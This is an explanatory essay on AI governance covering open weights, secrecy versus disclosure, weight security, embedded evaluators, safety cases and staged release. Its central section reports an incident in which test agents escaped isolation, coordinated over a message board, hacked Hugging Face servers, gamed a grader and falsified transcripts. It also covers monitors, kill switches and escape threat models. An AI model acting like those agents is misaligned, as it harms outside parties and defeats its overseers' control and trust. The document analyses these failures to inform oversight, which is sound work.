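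By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were publishing safety tests and some research while keeping the weights of their best models private. OpenAI publishes detailed system cards, and Pachocki released some of its log-perplexity figures in a separate post, but the company hasn't described the architecture of GPT-6 Astra. The open models from these companies are weaker. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. It scores about 141 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared to GPT-5's 150. Google published the weights of a small model, Gemma 4 31B, in April 2026, with some restrictions on their use.

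Closed developers also hide much of their models' reasoning from customers. Tom's Hardware reports that this makes distillation harder, which protects the leading developers. But it keeps most outside researchers from studying the chains of thought that many safety monitors rely on.

The leading open models used to come mostly from Meta. By February 2026, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), all the open models people were discussing came from China. Meta released Muse Spark in April without publishing the weights. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek publish the weights of their leading models. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but not those of some of the strongest, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus. Some American companies have since returned to open models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes two October releases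 aimed at businesses.

A company that trails the leaders gives up less by publishing its weights, and may win users who would otherwise pay for a stronger model. This may be why the Chinese developers publish theirs, and they could stop if one of them took the lead. Open weights show a model's size and structure, but not the data or the full method that produced it.

### Sharing safety research

Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He thinks outsiders may help safety research more than capability research. Independent critics are especially useful for safety because a developer that overrates its system's safety may learn this only after an accident, whereas one that overrates its abilities soon finds out. Outsiders may also care more about the public than do employees whose income depends on the product. But he notes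 that safety research is already fairly open, so a general move towards openness could speed up capability research more than safety research.

Some safety research also improves capability directly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI then used the method to train ChatGPT, whose release made the race much more intense.

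Publishing a safety technique can be worthwhile even if it helps rivals catch up a little. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.4, publishes a technique that halves the capability it loses for each unit of safety. Even if its lead shrinks to 0.15, its safety level rises to 0.6. Publication would make the leader less safe than before only if its lead fell below 0.1. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real paper, but the example shows why a developer should weigh the safety gain against the lost lead instead of refusing to publish anything that helps rivals.

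Tests of whether a model deceives its users or evades its monitors are among the safer things to publish, because they are little help in building a better model. Methods that make training more reliable are harder to separate from capability research. A developer could share those privately with its rivals' safety teams, or publish them once its rivals have found something similar.

Research that reveals flaws needs careful timing. The Firefox attacks were possible because the fixes were public before users had them. Publishing a new way around a model's safeguards creates the same problem. The developer of a closed model can fix its servers before the paper comes out, but the developer of an open model cannot update every copy.

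## Secret projects, disclosure and the security of model weights

Secrecy can mean hiding a project's methods, which makes them harder for rivals to copy; hiding its progress, which gives the public, governments and rivals nothing to react to; or guarding its model weights, which keeps a thief from running the finished model. A developer can hide its methods and still tell the public how capable its best model is.

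A project can guard its weights and still disclose its progress, as OpenAI does with its system cards. Publishing a model's test scores doesn't help anyone run it. Conversely, a project could hide its progress from its own country's public and legislators while foreign spies read its files and copy its weights.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, warns of roughly that outcome in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He guessed in 2025 that the public typically heard of a new capability three to nine months after a company first had it. He expects a company that has AGI to keep it secret for longer, while using it to build still more powerful systems. Its leaders would fear that disclosure would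 bring a public backlash, faster rivals and orders to slow down. Secrecy would also become easier, because AI would do the work of many people who might otherwise talk. Kokotajlo does expect the leaders to tell the White House, but a president who already supports the project is more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. Kokotajlo worries most about faults that make a system try to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, one such fault could be catastrophic. He expects hurried, automated development to produce several, and thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe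 is aligned.

More reviewers would help if they noticed different things. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting a fault, independently of the others. Thirty reviewers would all miss it about 55% of the time, but 300 would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time. Real reviewers share blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses in a company's reasoning, although the company may not act on them. In May 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample and framing made it weak evidence of the overall risk.

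Kokotajlo also worries about what happens if the system works as intended. The few people in control could order it to help them take over the government. Even leaders with no such ambition might be tempted to misuse it. For example, if they had made reckless decisions earlier, they might fear being put on trial once they gave up power, and ask the AI how to avoid it.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would cause an intense race, which somebody who cut corners would win, and that the best protection was for responsible people to get to AGI first. He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He compares this to the Manhattan Project. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but Stalin learned more about it from his spies than Congress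 knew. Kokotajlo also decided he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power, because even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise that keeps the weights secure while telling the public what the latest systems can do. Once a company's models passed agreed test scores, it would publish its best internal results and a safety case, which anyone could criticize. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model its staff were using, and let employees criticize the safety case without asking permission. Kokotajlo is less sure of these policies than of the argument behind them. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, although many more people would inform and criticize them.

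One commenter on the post doubts that going public would spread power. The commenter argues that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of a whole population, so either the government would take control of the system or a badly flawed process would choose its goals. This is a serious problem for Kokotajlo's hope of spreading power, but less of a problem for his safety argument, because outsiders can look for faults without first agreeing on what the system should do.

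### Whether disclosure speeds up rivals

The case for secrecy is that rivals learn from an announcement that a goal is within reach. Other companies might then drop precautions to catch up, and a foreign government might spend more on its own project or try to steal or sabotage the leader's. In some race models, learning that a rival is close can make developers take more risks. Both sides can accept that a tight race is dangerous and that a few dozen reviewers are too few. They disagree about Kokotajlo's claim that disclosure would barely change what rivals do because they already know about the leader's progress and are racing as hard as they can.

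There is some evidence that foreign governments know about secret work at AI companies. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They say Chinese intelligence may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, but many of their sources are anonymous and some passages are redacted, so outsiders can't check much of it.

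The claim that rivals are already racing as hard as they can is more doubtful. Soviet spies were reporting on the atomic bomb by 1941, yet Stalin made a Soviet bomb a top priority only in August 1945, after the United States had used two against Japan. A public demonstration can therefore speed up a rival even when years of secret reports have not. Today's leading developers also aren't going at full speed. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, and OpenAI has paused some of its training. Either company might cut a delay short if it learned of a rival's breakthrough.

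Some disclosures also help rivals more than others. Kokotajlo points out that the arguments in a safety case don't help anyone build a better model. Rivals learn more from capability results, and if 10,000 researchers had access to an unreleased model, some could collect its outputs for distillation. A company could therefore publish its safety case early and give fewer people access to the model.

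The timing of disclosure matters more as research speeds up. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, recorded in September 2025, Kokotajlo said that a six-month delay in telling the public is no big deal while progress is fairly slow, but would be unacceptable once a company had fully automated its AI research. On Genewein and colleagues' estimates, effective compute now roughly triples in six months, but would grow about 470-fold if algorithms improved ten times as fast. An announcement delayed by six months would then describe a system far behind the company's best. But early news would also be more useful to a rival that could still respond.

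### What it takes to protect the weights

People who disagree about disclosure can still agree on protecting the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attack each should stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
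| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

To reach the middle levels, a company has to keep the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let very few employees copy them, and watch for insiders who might help a thief. The top level requires isolated networks and specialized hardware. The RAND researchers expected companies to need years, and probably government help, to get there.

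One useful defence is to limit how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, since the files are so large. If a model takes up two terabytes and the system can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief needs at least 23 days to copy it over the network. The same connection can carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, enough to serve many users. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Such limits don't stop someone who steals a disk or has tampered with the equipment that enforces them.

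Tampering is a particular concern when the attacker is a state. Harris and Harris note that American data centres depend on key components from China, and that most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. An attacker could plant a weakness in a part before the developer switched it on. Replacing these suppliers would take years. Harris and Harris recommend building a new data centre with security designed in from the start, and disrupting hostile projects through counterintelligence. A foreign government could also pressure employees through their families or finances, so the developer would need to screen and monitor its staff.

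Companies seem to have been far from this in 2025. Security staff told Kokotajlo that the Chinese government had probably already penetrated their companies and could take what it really wanted. The staff saw their job as making theft difficult and annoying. This matches what Harris and Harris heard, but both accounts come from unnamed insiders and may share some sources. Harris and Harris add that most of the American companies had improved their security somewhat since 2024.

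Some newer security measures are meant mainly to stop models from escaping. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models on computing clusters with no internet connection. It began doing this after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it tests for weak points by having its strongest models try to escape. Isolating the clusters should also make it harder to steal models remotely. It offers less protection against a dishonest employee, and models need other safeguards once staff start using them for everyday work.

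### Theft and the safety lead

A thief who copies the weights gets the leader's model without having to develop it. In the 2013 race model, the leader's safety level falls to zero when its lead does. But if the leader doesn't know about the theft, it would keep its safety level at 0.4 in the earlier example, and the thief could win with a level just below that. The chance of disaster would stay at about 60% until the leader discovered the theft, and then both would drop their precautions.

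Harris and Harris describe an even worse possibility, in which China copies the work of an American company that is close to superintelligence, sabotages the company, and has Chinese developers finish building the system. They conclude that until American companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". This is slightly overstated, because Chinese companies have much less computing power, so they could run fewer copies of a stolen model and would take longer to improve it. But the American company could no longer count on having a lead of several months to use for safety work.

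Security also uses up some of the lead it protects. If a developer is L months ahead, suppose that better security would cost it k months and reduce the chance of theft from p to q. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, better security leaves the developer with a longer lead on average when

k < L(p − q)/(1 − q).

If security measures cut the chance of theft from 60% to 20%, they are worth up to three months of delay to a company with a six-month lead, but only about two weeks to one with a one-month lead. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why companies in a close race might neglect security even if they take the threat seriously. A former OpenAI researcher, who said he was guessing, suggested to Harris and Harris that the company's leaders expected little punishment for poor security but would lose a great deal if they fell behind.

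A government could remove some of this pressure by requiring the same protection from every company, but developers in other countries might still use the delay to catch up.

### Embedded evaluators

Companies can also disclose their progress to a few outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors working inside a developer with roughly an employee's access. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at OpenAI.

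Outside testers usually had much less access before then. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the model remotely and could read its full chain of thought, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring system. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators weren't free to disclose what it had removed.

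Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site and had so much material to review that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The team acknowledged that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI.

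Anthropic went further in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that it gave the researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can say that it has removed something and whether it agrees with the removal.

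Six independent researchers can't read everything a large AI company produces, even with employee-level access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

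Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, and some evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

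OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the company's terms with those reported by the evaluators and the press.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which employees they can talk to |
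| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal computations during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

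ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more than outside testers used to get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) focuses on critics' objection that it still isn't the "employee level" access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

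Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. But Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

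OpenAI replied to NPR that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. AI companies do have reason to be cautious, since evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information. Having evaluators use secure company laptops reduces the risk of theft, but that risk doesn't explain why an evaluator inside the building needs approval to talk to someone.

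These programmes add perhaps a few dozen reviewers, far fewer than Kokotajlo wants. They also may not prevent secret development, because an evaluator could know that a company had automated its research and still be unable to tell the public. METR's terms at Anthropic seem to allow more freedom to warn the public than Transluce's at OpenAI, which rule out public results on internal models.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search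 their phones for messages to evaluators.

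## Safeguards before training and internal use

Many safety rules take effect when a developer releases a model, but a model can cause harm long before that. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. Someone could steal a model that only the developer's staff use, or the staff could misuse it. A sufficiently capable model could copy its own weights to outside computers before its training finished, manipulate the people overseeing it, or speed up AI research until nobody could reliably monitor it.

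Internal use can also reveal faults that a company's tests have missed. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for very long tasks that had behaved badly in ways existing tests didn't cover. Only some staff had been using it. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It disclosed a much more serious case the next day.

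### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It left off the safeguards it puts on its products to find the limits of what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an isolated environment with no internet access. From 8 July, some got online and began leaving messages for each other. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

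About 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the report by METR and Redwood Research (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but took part anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes others that refused.

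Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the work, but they expected the grader to check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions. Either way, the attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got their answers.

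The dates come from OpenAI's summary and its longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test; they decide it can continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, repairs it and resumes testing |
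| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them to the break-in |

OpenAI therefore had about six weeks to act between its staff's first observation and the attack, and two weeks after the June alert. The leaders who handled the July repair didn't know how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

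A check at release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype it didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The problem began in training, where agents sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. During one of the training runs behind the prototype, the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication became sharply more common. By the time of a test at the end of training, the model would already have learned these habits.

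OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tests. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have been left, and they could still have shared what they found with others. A developer also needs some tests without safeguards to learn which safeguards its product needs. During those tests, it has to rely on isolation, monitoring and people ready to stop the work. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought in many training runs, but not in these tests.

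*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that researchers at the think tank GovAI warned at a briefing in Washington on 29 September that developers often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. Alan Chan of GovAI said that published safety tests may therefore not represent how companies use their models. Anthropic has acknowledged that its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but they all involve testing, and nobody has published a count of how often models run without safeguards in everyday internal work.

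### OpenAI's two pauses

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company was responding to the break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded during this time. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

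The monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. Even if it increased all of a developer's computing needs by 20%, the delay would be about four weeks at the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The real delay should be smaller, because developers use much of their computing power for other things. Rebuilding the research systems may have caused a longer delay. In August, many of Astra's training and testing jobs had yet to be moved to more secure environments.

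On 20 September, a model in training again got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November, OpenAI had a system called Control Room that could cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Raising and checking an alert before that order could take an hour, which now accounts for most of the delay. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, so a response within an hour would probably have prevented the attack, though a more capable group of agents might need less time.

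### What goes into a safety case

OpenAI ordered both pauses after something had gone wrong. A safety case requires a developer to explain why a run is safe enough before going ahead with it. Engineers have long used safety cases in other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI development, including training, as well as deployment.

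OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

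Suppose a developer plans a run in which its model will make a million attempts at various tasks. The developer is willing to accept a 0.1% chance that the run seriously harms anyone outside the company. A simple safety case might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of serious harm to outsiders is below 0.1% |
| Argument | For harm to happen, an agent must try something dangerous, get out of its isolated environment, and do the damage before anyone stops it |
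| Evidence | Tests of the model's behaviour, attempts to break the isolation, and trials of the monitors |
| Conditions that void the case | The model passes a set score on hacking tests, agents communicate without permission, a monitor fails, or someone changes the isolation |

The argument can be written as

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(escape | attempt) × P(not stopped | escape).

If the developer estimates these probabilities at 10%, 5% and 10%, the chance of harm is 0.05%, half the limit, but the three estimates are hard to justify.

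If the developer tests an early version of the model 1,000 times and sees nothing dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that the model tries something dangerous in less than about 0.3% of attempts. Over a million attempts, that would still allow about 3,000 dangerous ones. Ruling out even one would take millions of clean tests. The tests are also weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The developer should therefore assume that some agent will try something dangerous, which raises the chance of harm to 0.5%, five times the limit.

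The 5% estimate for the chance of escape could be based on 60 failed attempts by testers to break the isolation, since the same statistical rule would give that figure as an approximate upper limit. But this assumes that the testers' attempts resemble what the model will try. The purpose of the run is to make the model more capable, so test results from the first week may no longer hold in the last. OpenAI recommends attacking the isolation with versions of the model saved during training. This helps, but the developer would have to keep repeating the tests as the model improved.

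The last number depends on the one before it, because a model skilled enough to escape may also be good at avoiding monitors. If monitors and staff failed to stop half of such escapes in time, instead of a tenth, the chance of harm would rise to 2.5%, 25 times the limit. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The changes were small, and OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people, not just the automatic grader. Still, a developer can't assume that its records will stay accurate when a model has a reason to change them.

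OpenAI's guidelines cover all three steps. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for developers to fix broken tasks, avoid rewarding models that cheat, set limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested, and stop any run that exceeds those limits. Developers should also strengthen isolation and keep records that nobody can alter. These measures would make harm less likely, but none of them provides a way to calculate the first probability for a model that doesn't exist yet.

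The voiding conditions may be more useful in practice than the numbers. On 27 June, staff on call had to decide whether agents exchanging messages was a good enough reason to stop a test. If OpenAI had already agreed that this would void its safety case, it would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the next incident may involve something nobody thought to list. Automatic rules help when people don't respond in time. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert before a deadline. It also wants developers to be able to trace where a faulty model's output has gone, since they may have used it to train or grade other models.

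The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described a wider system in which a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release to outside customers. In research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees start using a model for everyday work, it may have access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so safety depends more on whether the model is aligned. In the worked example, the safety case has its weakest evidence on alignment.

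In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz says he doesn't know whether OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks it would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full.

### Rules tied to capability

A developer can also decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability will require. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys them, but only Critical models also need them during development.

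The July incident exposed a weakness in this rule. The prototype that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI first said in August, while assessing Astra, that it might have a Critical model. OpenAI's agents therefore broke into another company apparently before the framework's strictest requirement applied. A second document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, covers externally deployed models, but covers internal ones only "in some cases" where they might get around oversight. The monitoring rules that OpenAI introduced after the incident apply below the Critical level, to any model at least as capable as Sol.

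Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company didn't have adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The argument for this condition is that if a careful company pauses without a lead, a less careful one may overtake it and develop the same dangerous capability with weaker safeguards.

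The pledge now applies least when the race is close, which is when most race models predict the greatest danger. The leading companies were nearly tied in November 2026, so a pledge that required a significant lead would probably have bound none of them. But a company may not keep an unconditional pledge in a close race either, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. Anthropic can still be more careful than it has promised, and it delayed training its next model in November. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise doesn't mention rivals, but it depends on what the company's leaders believe rather than on a test that others could apply.

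OpenAI's levels are easier for outsiders to check than a company's lead, because they concern what a model can do. But they take effect only after someone has measured the model. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends regular reports to a project's leaders, and extra reports when effective compute grows by a set amount or a model shows a listed capability. She wants the reporting thresholds set well below the pausing thresholds, so that leaders have time to act.

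The second trigger becomes important as research speeds up. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's framework set tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles about every three and a half months, so testing at each doubling adds little to a quarterly report. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, effective compute would double every three weeks, or about four times between quarterly reports.

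### When a company judges its own case

The people who write a company's safety case work for a business that loses money and time if a run is not approved. They may sincerely believe that the run is safe and still examine the evidence less critically than an opponent would. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reports that the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all sent their most serious decisions to bodies within their own corporate structures, such as boards and safety councils.

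OpenAI's guidelines try to reduce this problem by giving several senior managers a veto, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Suppose three reviewers each independently notice a flawed case half the time. At least one will then stop it about 88% of the time. If each also wrongly rejects a sound case 10% of the time, they will block 27% of sound cases, which is reasonable if a bad run would be much worse than a delay. Shared blind spots would reduce the benefit here too, especially among colleagues under the same competitive pressure.

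Hastings-Woodhouse would give others more say in the decision. Her report is about a project run by the US government, though she takes no position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to block new training runs or wider permissions for a model. The project would need a safety case at each major stage, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. One team would estimate the risks while others managed them, and auditors would check both. Employees could raise concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the project would have to record and resolve each concern.

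She also recommends an emergency channel like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar channel might have helped OpenAI, where staff saw agents exchanging messages in late May but the leaders of the July response still didn't understand what this meant. Her other three recommendations are a team to follow rival countries, research on verifying international agreements, and limits on automated AI research.

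Companies have a good argument for writing their own safety cases, because they know their systems best. In Britain's nuclear industry, for example, the operator writes the case and an independent regulator assesses it. AI companies have no equivalent regulator, and embedded evaluators only partly fill the gap. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, though they used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which would make outside scrutiny less dependent on staying on good terms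 with the company.

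## Releasing in steps or holding back

A developer that trusts a model enough to let its own staff use it must still decide who else can. OpenAI has long favoured releasing each system as it improves. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company argues that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand the systems, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes are fairly low. The company also says that it learns from how people use each model.

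OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for releasing systems in steps because OpenAI now expects AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If AI instead became powerful in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for it, by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this with GPT-2 in 2019.

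Users find faults that testers miss because they use a model far more. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations have only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but customers who have a million conversations a day would meet it about 100 times. If the company needs three days to notice and repair the fault, it would happen about 300 times in a full release and about three times in a trial with 1% of customers. Starting with a small trial suits faults that do limited harm each time, but offers little protection if one occurrence could be a catastrophe.

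Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, says in Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company* (2025) that gradual release works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. He doubts that OpenAI's new systems will always be so similar to its old ones. Automated research would make small steps even harder. By Genewein and colleagues' estimates, if algorithms improved ten times as fast, a company that now releases a model every three months would have to release one about every 17 days to keep its steps the same size. At that pace, the company could learn very little from each release.

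Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of GPT-2. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, so it was already practising gradual release. He also worried that the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of danger before it would hold anything back.

### A company with no product

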